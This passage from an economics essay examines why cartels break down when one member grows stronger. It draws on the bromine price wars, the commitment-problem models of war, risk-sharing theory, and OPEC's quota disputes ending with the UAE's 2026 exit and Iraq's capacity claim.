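In 1900 Dow built a plant with 20 times the capacity of most Ohio River firms. When its contract expired in 1902, it began selling through two competing distributors. The pool's contracts with the Ohio River firms expired two months later, and nobody renewed them. This part of the story is closest to the example because the pool ended when its contracts ran out and the strongest producer no longer wanted the terms.

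### Six price wars

Six price wars interrupted collusion in the bromine industry. Levenstein separates wars that began because firms couldn't tell whether a rival had broken the agreement (monitoring) from wars over its terms (bargaining).

| Period | Length in weeks | Total fall in price | How it began | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | 22 | 6% | German firms cut prices in America to push American firms out of Europe | Bargaining |
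| 1888 | 12 | 4% | German firms believed that Americans were exporting to Europe | Monitoring |
| 1891–92 | 82 | 39% | The pool's contracts expired and the firms disputed new terms | Bargaining |
| 1902 | 6 | 43% | Dow signed with competing distributors | Monitoring |
| 1903 | 21 | None | Dow raised its price and the old distributors refused to follow | Bargaining |
| 1905–08 | 201 | 57% | German firms retaliated for Dow's sales in Europe | Bargaining |

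The two monitoring wars were the shortest, and both ended after the firms exchanged assurances. In 1902 Dow and Mallinckrodt agreed by letter not to undercut the price published in the trade press. Levenstein calls monitoring wars short and mild, but the price fell further in 1902 than in 1891–92, so the two kinds of war differ more clearly in length than in how far prices fell.

The last war followed directly from Dow's new process, whose bromide had become pure enough to meet European standards. In 1902 Dow confirmed an agreement with the German cartel to stay out of Europe, but soon began secretly exporting there. The German firms cut their European price to 27 cents a pound. By Dow's account, they thought his costs were about 25 cents and expected the cut to stop him. When it didn't, they offered bromide in New York at 15 cents, half the going price, even though they had to pay a 7-cent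 import duty.

Dow stopped selling at home, stored his bromide and turned it into crystals to sell in Europe, where prices were higher. His company had debts, but its wealthy president told him not to worry about money. The American price eventually fell to 13 cents. Dow's competitors had been reluctant to believe that his costs were low, but his ability to keep selling at such prices convinced them.

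Dow's representatives crossed the Atlantic three times before the two sides settled in November 1908. The German firms left North America, and Dow left Europe in return for up to $32,000 a year, depending on the price. The next year Dow also got a guaranteed third of sales in the rest of the world. Herbert Dow wrote that, under the German firms' rules of commercial warfare, a firm that won a share of the market in a fight was entitled to keep it under a truce. Such a rule rewards both sides for cutting prices further.

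After the settlement, Dow held the American price at 19 cents for a year and a half, too low for the high-cost Ohio River firms to sell bromine profitably for conversion into bromides. In 1910 Dow contracted to buy the whole output of all but one of them, which put it in charge of the American side of the cartel that had once set its quota. The price gradually rose to 39 cents.

### What the wars show about cause

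The war of 1905–08 is an imperfect example of an innovation ending an agreement, because Dow had already secretly broken it. Levenstein classes the war as bargaining because the German firms cut their prices openly to force new terms, but it was also partly a punishment for Dow's cheating. Dow's entry into Europe depended on the purity of its product as well as its cost. The war of 1891–92 involved no new process. It lasted more than a year and a half because the bromine producers and their distributors couldn't agree on how to divide the profit.

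Prices and dates alone can't show what caused a price war. *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion* (Levenstein 1997) tested a theory in which firms use price wars to deter cheating that they can't observe directly. The theory implies that the chance of a war this week depends only on whether there was one last week. The data were consistent with this, but the six wars included only twelve switches between war and cooperation, and Levenstein notes that more complicated strategies would fit too.

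Other industries had similar open disputes with different causes. In 1896 Illinois Steel publicly slashed its price for steel rails after cooperating with the rail pool for years. It thought a lower price would increase sales enough to raise profits, and the pool gave way. A member whose costs had fallen would also have wanted a lower price, but Levenstein attributes this dispute to a disagreement about how much more buyers would purchase if the price fell.

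Among American makers of wire nails and newsprint in the 1890s, mass production made cheating more tempting for many firms at the same time, whereas in bromine new technology strengthened one producer's claim to a larger share. New nail and newsprint firms borrowed heavily to build plants that could produce extra units very cheaply, and they needed sales immediately to pay their debts. Their agreements collapsed because members secretly cut prices.

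Levenstein and Suslow cite Griffin's (1989) study of 54 international cartels, in which technological change was decisive in ending four, the cartels in rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate. The figure doesn't show whether the innovators were members or outsiders. It also excludes cartels that survived an innovation by giving the innovator better terms.

### Licensing and payments

A cartel can also satisfy an innovator by changing the payments between members instead of their shares of sales. Before the discovery, firm 1 could produce everything and pay firm 2 about 267 a period to stay out. Once firm 1's cost falls to 10, it would keep only 1,758 after that payment, which is less than it earns by competing. If the price is 55 and firm 1 pays about 169 instead, the agreement holds when the discount factor is at least 0.75, compared with the 0.9 that the firms need without payments.

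Licensing can produce the same result. Suppose firm 1 lets firm 2 use the new process for a royalty of 30 a unit. Firm 2's cost is still 40 a unit, but only 10 of that is production cost and the rest goes to firm 1. If firm 2 makes a quarter of the sales at a price of 55, it earns about 169 and firm 1 earns about 1,856, including royalties. The critical discount factor is again 0.75. Firm 2 keeps a working business, and a royalty probably attracts less suspicion than a payment for not selling.

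The size of the royalty matters. If firm 1 shared the process for free, both firms would have a cost of 10 and could sustain an even split at a discount factor of 0.5. But firm 1 would earn only about 1,013 from that split, and it could no longer earn 1,800 by competing, because firm 2 would already know the process.

*Collusion and Research Joint Ventures* (Miyagiwa 2009) models firms that collude on price while racing to innovate. When they do research separately, a discovery makes them unequal, which destabilises collusion both before and after the discovery. When they share the discovery, they stay equal and earn a larger total profit, so collusion becomes easier. Firms may find it easier to agree on sharing before they know who will make the discovery.

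The effect before the discovery probably arises because the firms expect the agreement to end. Like the risk that a firm will fail, this makes them less patient. For two identical firms, a 20% chance each period of a discovery that ends the collusion raises the critical discount factor from 0.5 to 0.625.

If sharing research helps rivals collude, some may form joint ventures partly for that reason. Sovinsky tests this in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, using American ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. In 1993 the American authorities revised their leniency policy, which affected the benefits of collusion but not those of joint research, and firms became less likely to join such ventures. This is consistent with a partly collusive purpose, but it doesn't show that any venture was formed to keep a particular innovator in a cartel.

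### Whether a cartel discourages the discovery

A cartel may also make its members less likely to innovate. In the example, cutting its cost from 20 to 10 is worth 600 a period to firm 1 if the firms compete. Inside the cartel, the cut is worth only 320 if the old quota stays in force, because firm 1 saves money on fewer units. If firm 1 can leave when the terms no longer suit it, the cut is worth 520. A cartel that can't hold its members to old quotas therefore discourages innovation much less than one that can.

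British evidence suggests that ending collusion has a small effect on innovation. Symeonidis, as reviewed by Levenstein and Suslow, found no apparent change in the number of innovations from research-intensive industries after a 1956 law led firms to abandon most price-fixing agreements. Those industries also became more concentrated, which may itself have affected innovation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of ending collusion.

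Outsiders may innovate as much as before even if members innovate less. Levenstein and Suslow cite a 1995 argument by Baker that established firms in a cartelised industry are less likely to adopt innovations than new entrants are. Dow started out as one of those entrants, and low-cost Brazilian tin later put pressure on the international tin agreement from outside.

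## The commitment problem when one member grows stronger

Herbert Dow's rivals learned how low his costs were only by fighting him, but cartel members can often see a change in strength coming, because a new plant going up or a mine running out is visible years before it affects sales. They then have to agree on today's quotas knowing that one of them will soon be able to ask for more. A member is rising if its outside option is improving relative to the others', and declining if its outside option is getting worse. When everyone expects a shift between a rising and a declining member, the agreement can fail before the shift happens.

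Political scientists worked out the argument for states deciding whether to go to war. War is expensive, so the balance of power can't explain it alone. Baliga and Sjostrom point out that the likely loser could hand over what it expects to lose, and both sides would save the cost of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states may miss such a bargain. First, each state knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a motive to exaggerate it. Second, there may be a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side can't bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger.

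### A promise the stronger side won't keep

Suppose a declining side and a rising side share a prize worth 1 per period. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so owning the whole prize forever is worth 10. Either side can start a fight, which reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. If they fight today, the declining side wins with probability 0.6. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining side and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the rising side, a total of 8, which is 2 less than they would share in peace. If the declining side took 60% of the prize in every period, it would have 6 and the rising side 4, and both would be better off than if they fought.

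Now suppose that from the next period on, the rising side would win with probability 0.8. It could then get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so it would refuse any division worth less than 7, and the declining side could keep at most 3. The most the rising side can credibly offer today is the whole of this period's prize, followed by a future worth 3:

1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

Fighting now is worth 5 to the declining side, so it fights. The rising side would promise to take only 40% forever, because that is worth 4 to it and fighting today is worth 3. But next period, keeping the promise would still be worth 4, while fighting would be worth 7. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point about states, which would both like the rising one to guarantee its restraint but know that the guarantee would be worthless.

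If the rising side's chance reached only 0.5, it could demand at most 4. The best offer today would then be 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and peace would hold.

These sums give the declining side everything that a later fight would have wasted. Next period, fighting would be worth 7 to the rising side and only 1 to the declining side, and whoever sets the terms gets the remaining 2. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining side makes the offers. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands, so the declining side can expect only 1 from next period on. The table shows the most the declining side can get by staying at peace today. It can get 5 by fighting.

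| Rising side's chance of winning from next period | Declining side makes the offers | Rising side makes the demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The peaceful result at 0.5 therefore depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's version the declining side fights if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and next period, and c is the declining side's cost of fighting. With the numbers above, a rise from 0.40 to just 0.46 is enough. When the declining side makes the offers, peace survives a rise to about 0.65.

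The commitment problem can arise even when both sides agree on who is stronger and by how much, and each knows what the other wants. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it expects a bad peace later, not because it expects an attack. His main example is 1914, when German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia had reason to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it was enough to cause one.

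### The speed of the shift

Powell gives a general condition under which a fight is certain. Let V be the value of the whole prize, R₁ and D₁ what the rising and declining sides can secure by fighting today, and R₂ what the rising side can secure by fighting next period. No peaceful agreement can hold if

δR₂ − R₁ > V − (R₁ + D₁).

The left-hand side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right-hand side is the gain from agreeing. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 7 − 3 = 3.3 and the gain is 10 − 8 = 2, so they fight. If the rising side's chance of winning reaches only 0.5, the shift is 0.6 and they can avoid a fight. The more a fight would destroy, the easier peace becomes, because there is more to gain from agreeing.

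The same rise does less damage if it comes slowly. If the rising side's chance of winning a fight goes from 0.4 to 0.8 in four equal steps, one per period, the declining side can take the whole prize for four periods and 30% of it afterwards. That is worth about 5.4 to the declining side, so it has no reason to fight. The rising side is willing to wait because it will get the other 70% later. Just before the last step, fighting would be worth 6 to it, while waiting one more period is worth 6.3.

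With three steps, the same plan is worth only 4.9 to the declining side, which therefore fights, even though none of the steps is large enough to meet Powell's condition. A shift that meets the condition makes a fight certain, but smaller shifts can also lead to one, because several moderate losses can add up to a total that isn't worth accepting.

The rising side may do better by limiting its own growth in strength. If it could cap its chance of winning at 0.65, it could offer the declining side 5.05 today, which the declining side would accept. The rising side would then get 4.95 instead of the 3 it expects from a fight. Fearon uses this reasoning to explain an old diplomatic custom in which European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack.

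Savings would also help. In the original example, the rising side's best offer falls short by 1.3. If it had savings of 1.3, it could hand them over along with the first period's prize and still come out with 5. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, traces several kinds of conflict to the same shortage of immediate means. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups, a poor majority in power would like to keep taxes low for long enough to satisfy the rich. But it can't cut them below zero this year, and the rich don't believe it will keep them low once the danger of a coup has passed. In Fearon's model of civil war, a temporarily weak government can't hand rebels enough in one period to make up for what they will lose when it recovers.

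### Price wars and walking out

For a cartel, fighting usually means a price war or a race to build capacity. Neither fits the example exactly, because there the winner of a war keeps the prize for good. In the 20-and-40 market, the high-cost firm earns nothing by competing, whether firm 1's cost is 20 or 10, so it gains nothing by starting a price war a year early.

A declining member has a reason to fight early only if the price war secures something that lasts. It might bankrupt the rising member, stop it from finishing a plant, or win customers who won't go back. The German bromine firms' rule about truces gave a price war this kind of lasting effect. But a price war usually ends with all the firms still in business and the same one still getting stronger. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a similar objection to the theory of war. If one side is growing stronger, it isn't clear how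 fighting solves the problem unless it destroys one side, and most wars don't.

A rival can also try to prevent the growth. Debs and Monteiro, whose work the post at Political Violence at a Glance discusses, argue that large, fast shifts in power between states usually come from deliberate military investment, which a rival can deter with threats if it sees the investment in time. A cement works is hard to hide, but other producers may not learn of an improvement to a chemical process like Dow's until the goods appear.

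Some concessions make the rising side stronger still. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. A larger quota can have the same effect if it pays for a larger plant, which then supports a claim to an even larger quota. But Fearon showed that states never need to fight over such concessions as long as each one is small and changes the balance only slightly. Powell calculates that if a fight destroys a fraction d of the prize, a fight is certain only if one side's chance of winning jumps by at least d/(1 − d). If a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. A cartel can move quotas a point at a time, so this danger is probably small for most cartels, unless a plant has to be very large to be worth building.

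More often, expected change threatens a cartel by removing the future profits that deter cheating. In the earlier 80–20 agreement in the 20-and-40 market, with a discount factor of 0.8, if both firms know that firm 1's cost will fall to 10 next period, they also know that no agreement can hold after that. Neither firm then loses anything later by cheating now. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 can earn 800 by undercutting, compared with 160 by keeping to the agreement, so collusion ends a period early. If the firms know that the fall will come in ten periods, the same reasoning rules out collusion in the ninth period, then the eighth, and so on back to the present, provided that the only punishment is a return to competition.

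This need not happen if the firms don't know the date, because the risk then only makes them less patient. It also need not happen if they are patient enough to sustain a new agreement after the change. With a discount factor of 0.95, they could move to a 90–10 split when firm 1's cost falls, so firm 2 would still have something to lose by cheating beforehand.

Unlike Fearon's states, the rising member can also leave without fighting, as the United Arab Emirates did when it left OPEC. As the six-firm example showed, an outsider can earn far more than a member, so leaving can be much more attractive than winning a price war. The remaining members can make leaving less attractive by threatening to give up the cartel themselves, but carrying out the threat would cost them their own cartel profits, so they may not mean it.

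Members who foresee this shift will disagree about how long an agreement should run. A declining member wants to fix today's shares for as long as possible, while a rising one wants a short contract or none yet. Dow's 1897 contract still held the company to its old quota two years after it had built its large plant. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied how states use limited treaty terms to manage such uncertainty. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that patience makes this kind of bargaining harder. Patient members find an agreement easier to enforce, but they also have more to gain from holding out for better terms, because they expect to live with those terms for longer.

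### Shares that move just far enough

Economists who study informal insurance also assume that nobody can enforce a promise, but they reach a more hopeful answer. Kocherlakota's *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (1996) examines how far two people with unreliable incomes can insure each other when either can walk away at any time. The set-up appears in an earlier version, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1993). Each period, a fixed total income is divided at random between the two, and each sees what the other received. Whoever receives more can give some to the other. If either fails to pay the agreed amount, they permanently stop helping each other.

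One of his examples shows how this limits the sharing. Each period, one of two people, chosen at random, gets an income of 1 and the other gets nothing. Their discount factor is 0.5, and satisfaction is the square root of what a person consumes. If they always shared equally, each would get a total satisfaction of about 1.41. The person with the income could instead keep all of it today, for a satisfaction of 1, and live on their own income afterwards, which adds another 0.5. Equal sharing fails because this total of 1.5 is higher.

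A smaller transfer does work. If the lucky person keeps 64% and gives away 36%, their satisfaction is 0.8 today, and the future, in which chance decides who is lucky each time, is worth 0.7. The total of 1.5 is just enough to keep the lucky person from leaving. With a discount factor of about 0.59 or more, they could share equally. Kocherlakota proves that when both people are patient enough to sustain some form of full sharing, the best agreements reach full sharing in the long run. When they aren't, each person's consumption keeps rising and falling with income.

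Thomas and Worrall described the adjustment in 1988 for an employer and a worker, neither of whom can be sure that the other will stay. The wage stays the same until one of them would do better elsewhere, and then it moves just far enough to keep that one. In the earlier case of two firms dividing 100 a year, any share for the large firm between 68 and 72 would have saved the cartel. Under this rule, the large firm gets 68, and the split stays at 68–32 until one of the firms is tempted to leave. If the small firm later needed 36 to stay, the split would move to 64–36 and no further.

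This rule describes the best agreement the two firms could keep, which may not be the one they would reach. Kocherlakota says he does not try to explain how people would arrive at it. If the large firm knows the small one will accept 28, it has an incentive to ask for 72. Under the rule, a demand for more than 68 counts as a breach, and the small firm must be willing to respond by ending the cartel. Fearon notes a similar weakness on the declining side in his own model. The declining side wouldn't need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later instead of giving in to larger demands.

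Two features of the insurance model sustain cooperation. First, leaving early doesn't lock in good luck, because a person who leaves today faces the same uncertain income as one who leaves next year. In Fearon's model, by contrast, the declining side fights today so that today's odds apply to the whole future. Second, the insured people expect their luck to change. The rich one gives because their positions may be reversed next time. Someone certain to stay rich forever would give nothing, and a cartel member whose costs have fallen permanently is in nearly the same position.

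### Paying for strength in money

Changing the shares can also waste profit, as moving sales to the high-cost firm did in the 20-and-40 market. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay argue in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* that states face the same problem, and that efficient agreements generally need side payments. They draw on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain easily and pay each other will reach the efficient arrangement, whoever starts in the stronger position.

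In their model, one side proposes both a policy and a payment, and the other accepts or refuses. In a made-up cartel, for example, a large member can leave sales districts, or parts of them, to a small one. Leaving x districts is worth 20x − x² to the small member and costs the large one x². The total gain is greatest at five districts, which are worth 75 to the small member and cost the large one 25.

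Without payments, the large member gives up only as many districts as it must. If the small member's outside option is 36, the large member gives up two districts, and the total gain is 32 instead of 50. If the outside option rises to 64, it gives up four. With payments, the large member gives up five districts in both cases and charges the small member 39 when its outside option is 36 and 11 when it is 64. The shift in strength changes how much the small member pays, but not how the market is divided. Similarly, in the 20-and-40 market, firm 1 could keep making all the goods after its cost fell and pay firm 2 less.

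Kennard and colleagues describe a real case of a state paying to keep a policy. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled against American cotton subsidies after a complaint from Brazil. The United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year.

They then add an expected shift in power and a limit on how much the growing side can pay. A very small shift changes nothing. A somewhat larger one changes the payments but leaves the policy efficient. Beyond that, the payments reach their limit, and the two sides can avoid fighting only by adopting a less efficient policy. If the shift is larger still, they fight. This suggests that in a cartel, cash would move first, then quotas would shift towards members with higher production costs, and then the cartel would collapse. A cartel whose payments would leave evidence for prosecutors has a low limit on what its members can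 pay, and would reach the later stages sooner.

Kennard and colleagues find that payments can make a breakdown more likely when the proposer doesn't know how good the other side's outside option is. If the proposer loses little by conceding on policy, it may make a more generous offer when it can't offer payments. They also find that a proposer who doesn't know how much the other side values a concession may make an offer that only a partner who values it highly would accept. They assume that both sides carry out any offer they accept. Cartel members have no such guarantee, so they must find a way to enforce the payments too.

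### Which model fits which cartel

Fearon's and Powell's argument applies when a fight can settle matters for a long time, the rising member can't pay enough in advance, and the shift in strength is large compared with what the agreement earns. It implies that the declining member attacks before the shift happens. The insurance model fits members whose fortunes fluctuate and who can leave, but can't make a temporary advantage permanent by leaving. It implies that shares stay fixed until a member threatens to leave, then change by small amounts. The side-payment model needs members who can pay each other and know roughly what the others could earn alone.

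The bromine industry doesn't fit any of them well. Dow was the rising member for years, yet nobody started a war to stop it from building its large plant. The German attack came later and was closer to a punishment than an early strike. The German firms eventually paid Dow to stay away, as Kennard and colleagues would expect, but only after a long war.

A member that keeps growing stronger puts the most strain on the rule of small adjustments. Each revision moves the shares in the same direction, leaving the declining member with less above the minimum that would keep it loyal. Eventually the minimum shares for the two members can add up to more than the whole, and then even a prompt revision cannot keep them together.

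## OPEC's baseline disputes and the members who left

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has spent more than forty years revising its members' shares as their strength changed. Five oil-producing states founded it in Baghdad in 1960, and since 2016 it has set output together with Russia, Kazakhstan and other producers in a wider group called OPEC+. Its members are governments, which don't need to hide from competition authorities and often argue over quotas in public.

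### From baseline to quota

OPEC+ usually gives each member a baseline, a reference level of output, and then decides how far below it the member must stay. Libnanews distinguishes four figures. Capacity is what a country could produce over the long term, and the baseline is the figure members accept in bargaining. The quota is the baseline minus the agreed cut. Output is what the country actually pumps, which may be above or below its quota.

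Suppose three members have baselines of 10, 5 and 5 million barrels a day and want to sell 18 million in total. Each cuts by 10%, which gives quotas of 9, 4.5 and 4.5. If the second member persuades the others to raise its baseline to 6, the same cut lets it sell 5.4, and the total rises to 18.9. To get back to 18, everyone must cut by about 14%. The second member then sells 5.14, and the others sell 8.57 and 4.29. The second member gains either way, and the others lose through a lower price or smaller quotas.

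In 2026 Iraq claimed a capacity of 5.2 million barrels a day, while outside consultants put it at 4.9 million. If Iraq's baseline equals its capacity and the cut is 10%, using the higher figure raises its quota by 270,000 barrels a day, worth about $7 billion a year at $70 a barrel.

Members can check how much oil a country sells far more easily than how much it could sell. The surest way to prove spare capacity is to use it, which breaks the quota, just as Dow could prove his low costs only by selling through a price war. OPEC monitors output with estimates from outside firms ("secondary sources") because a member that oversells has a reason to underreport. A dispute over baselines can reverse that incentive. Iraq reported almost 4.9 million barrels a day for October 2026, while the secondary sources put its output at 4.491 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review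 that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*. Its quota was 4.431 million. Iraq reported a much bigger breach than the outside estimates implied, probably because high output supported its claim to a larger baseline.

### Reported reserves in the 1980s

OPEC introduced quotas in 1982, when demand for its oil was falling, and members argued over how to set them. One option was to base them on each country's reserves, the oil it could still extract. Kuwait reported about 93 billion barrels at the end of 1984, up from about 67 billion a year earlier. By 1990 Iran, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Venezuela and Saudi Arabia had each raised their reported reserves by half or more, and new discoveries explain little of the increase.

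Critics have long suspected that these governments raised their reserve estimates to get larger quotas. The timing supports them, since several rivals made large revisions within a few years of each other, during negotiations. But the revisions may also have been legitimate. Foreign companies had made many of the older estimates before governments nationalised the industry, and they may have estimated cautiously. Venezuela also began to count more of its very heavy oil. OPEC never published a formula that tied quotas to reserves, so it isn't clear how much the revisions increased anyone's quota.

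Raising a reserve figure costs almost nothing. Raising capacity costs billions, and the owner then has an expensive reason to want a larger quota.

### Qatar and Angola

Qatar left OPEC on 1 January 2019, a month after announcing its decision. It pumped about 600,000 barrels of oil a day, less than 2% of OPEC's total, so like any very small producer it gave up little by leaving. It earned most of its money from natural gas, which OPEC doesn't regulate, and its energy minister said it wanted to concentrate on gas. Politics may also have played a part, although Qatar denied it. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had cut their trade and transport links with Qatar in 2017.

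Angola's output peaked at nearly 2 million barrels a day around 2008 and had fallen to about 1.1 million by 2023, as its offshore fields aged and investment lagged. In June 2023 OPEC+ lowered the 2024 quotas of Angola and other African producers that couldn't meet their old ones, and asked outside consultancies to check how much those countries could produce. At the same meeting it raised the UAE's 2024 quota by 200,000 barrels a day. In November OPEC+ set Angola's quota at 1.11 million. Angola wanted 1.18 million and announced in December that it would leave OPEC.

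The disputed 70,000 barrels a day were less than 0.1% of world demand, and Angola could hardly have pumped them anyway. It could do nearly as well outside OPEC as inside. Its quota already matched what it could produce, so staying brought no extra sales, and the other members' cuts would support the price either way. Leaving also spared it any further quota cuts and let it expand if investment revived its fields. Angola's declining output reduced the quota it could demand, which might have made it willing to settle for less, but it also reduced what the other members could offer it for staying.

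The two exits did little to weaken the group's control of the market. Losing a large producer with spare capacity is more serious, and the UAE had been moving toward leaving for several years.

### The UAE's stand in 2021

By the summer of 2021 OPEC+ was restoring output that it had cut during the pandemic, and it wanted to extend its agreement from April to December 2022. Most baselines dated from October 2018. The UAE's was 3.168 million barrels a day, and the country had since invested heavily in new capacity. It would not accept the extension unless the group raised that baseline to 3.8 million. The talks broke down in early July, and two weeks later the group agreed on a compromise of 3.5 million from May 2022.

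To get that agreement, the group also raised the baselines of Saudi Arabia and Russia by 500,000 barrels a day each, and those of Iraq and Kuwait by 150,000 each. The UAE, which had forced the revision, received about a fifth of the total increase, but its share of the five countries' combined baselines rose only from 9.7% to 10.2%. When members settle a claim by raising other members' baselines too, the others lose less share, and the rising member gains much less than its new baseline suggests.

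The previous section's rule, that shares move just far enough to keep a member loyal, fits this episode fairly well. The UAE threatened to block the deal, got part of what it asked for, and stayed for almost five more years, but its capacity kept growing.

### The UAE leaves

The UAE announced in April 2026 that it would leave both OPEC and OPEC+, and did so on 1 May, after 59 years in OPEC. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports that a $150 billion investment plan at the state oil company, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC), had helped raise the country's capacity by nearly 40% in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day. ADNOC had also brought forward its target of 5 million from 2030 to 2027. The UAE's 2026 quota was about 3.4 million, close to its capacity in 2020, which these figures imply was about 3.5 million.

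Iraq's quota was about 90% of the capacity that the consultants found, compared with 70% for the UAE. If the UAE's quota had also been about 90% of its capacity, it would have been nearly 4.4 million barrels a day, almost a million more than it got. The other members would have had to cut their own quotas by that amount or accept a lower price.

The idle wells made leaving attractive. If the UAE pumped 4.85 million barrels a day instead of 3.4 million, its oil revenue would rise unless the price fell by more than 30%. The extra 1.45 million barrels a day would be a little over 1% of world demand, and would probably lower the price by much less than 30% unless the remaining members also started pumping freely.

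The first results fit this account, although the figures are in dispute. According to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, OPEC's secondary sources put the UAE's output at 3.917 million barrels a day in September 2026. That is 470,000 more than its May quota would have been if it had stayed. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly oil-importing countries, estimated 4.4 million. ADNOC told Reuters that the data were wrong but didn't identify the errors or offer its own figures. Even the higher estimate is well below the UAE's claimed capacity of 4.85 million, so the country had not yet shown that it could pump that much.

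### The war, Hormuz and Saudi Arabia

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Gulf's oil exports, and attacked energy facilities in neighbouring states. The UAE's output fell by 45% in March, to 1.89 million barrels a day. It announced its exit from OPEC within weeks, so the war, rather than the baseline dispute, could explain its departure.

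The dispute over the UAE's quota was much older, however, and the quota was already limiting output before the war. The September figure was 15% above February's, which implies that the UAE pumped about 3.4 million barrels a day in February, almost exactly its quota. Neil Quilliam of Chatham House, a London research institute, told The National that the exit had always been more about "timing than intent".

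The war does help to explain the timing. Normally, a member thinking of leaving has to consider retaliation, above all from Saudi Arabia, which has the most spare capacity. In 2020, after Russia refused to cut output, Saudi Arabia raised its own and the price collapsed. In April 2026 much of the Gulf's oil couldn't reach buyers, so the remaining members had little oil to flood the market with. Amena Bakr of the analytics firm Kpler said the announcement came when it couldn't really affect the market. The blockade had suspended the cartel's main punishment, which was probably a better reason for the UAE to leave then than the war's damage to its own output.

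The war also complicates the evidence from September. Richard Bronze of the consultancy Energy Aspects says that since June the UAE has produced more than it did before the war mainly because it took risks to restart exports earlier than its neighbours. It expanded transfers between ships to move oil beyond the strait. Rahul Choudhary of Rystad Energy, another consultancy, says that leaving OPEC clearly helped. Both can be right, because the UAE couldn't have delivered the oil without taking those risks, and with a quota it would have had to stop at about 3.45 million barrels a day or break its agreement. The September figures therefore show that the quota would have constrained the UAE, but not how much it will produce once its neighbours can export freely again.

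The UAE's rivalry with Saudi Arabia is harder to separate from the quota as a cause of its exit. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* attributes the exit to anger at "Saudi-led quotas". The two governments had also competed for foreign investment and backed different factions in Yemen. A government that resented Saudi leadership would probably complain about its quota however large the quota was, and a low quota would itself cause resentment. The rivalry may have made the UAE less willing to wait, but it doesn't explain why a country would spend $150 billion on capacity it wasn't allowed to use.

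The UAE also left eight months before OPEC+ was due to replace the old baselines with ones based on measured capacity, which seemed likely to favour it. It may have left anyway because a higher baseline doesn't guarantee a higher quota, since the group can deepen the cuts. The UAE had also disputed earlier assessments of its capacity, so it may not have trusted the new one. In the terms of the previous section, the other members couldn't bind themselves in 2026 to give the UAE a larger quota in 2027.

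### Outside consultants measure capacity

OPEC+ ministers had approved the reform on 30 November 2025. An outside firm would assess each country's maximum sustainable capacity, and the group would use the results as the reference for its 2027 baselines. MEES (2025), an energy newsletter, called the agreement historic. The Texas firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton carried out most of the assessments.

The plan had exceptions for countries under sanctions. According to Argus Media, a non-American firm would assess Russia's and Venezuela's capacity, and Iran's would be set at its average output from August to October 2026. OPEC+ made this plan before the war, which turned output in those months into a poor guide to what Iran can pump in peacetime.

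An independent assessment can narrow disagreements over how strong each member is, but it does nothing about the commitment problem. It may even encourage members to add capacity before the next review, as the Norwegian cement cartel's sharing rule did.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as "sustainable" capacity. Russia pumped 8.4 million barrels a day in October 2026 against a quota of almost 10 million, partly because of Ukrainian attacks on its energy facilities. If the damage is temporary, Russia's capacity is much higher than its output, but if it lasts, Russia's capacity has declined and its quota is out of date. Jorge Leon of Rystad Energy points out that every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary. That argument is probably stronger for the Gulf producers that can't export through Hormuz.

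### Iraq's claim

Iraq has long complained that quotas prevent it from paying for reconstruction. In June 2026, weeks after the UAE left OPEC, Iraq threatened to leave too, but later withdrew the threat. It then disputed the consultants' assessment of its production capacity in November. Several of the figures below come from UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of production capacity*, which relays a report by the website OilPrice, and the others come from press reports of the dispute.

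| Figure for Iraq | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Quota in force | 4.431 |
| Output in October 2026, secondary sources | 4.491 |
| Capacity, IEA estimate | 4.87 |
| Output in October 2026, Iraq's own report | 4.888 |
| Capacity, consultants' preliminary assessment | 4.9 |
| Capacity, Iraq's letter to OPEC | 5.2 |
| Quota Iraq is seeking | 5.9 |

Some reports round the consultants' figure to 5 million. The IEA's estimate is close to theirs, which counts against Iraq's claim. Iraq's own numbers are also hard to reconcile, since the quota it wants is 700,000 barrels a day more than the capacity it claimed in its letter. The 5.9 million may be an opening bid or refer to capacity Iraq plans to build.

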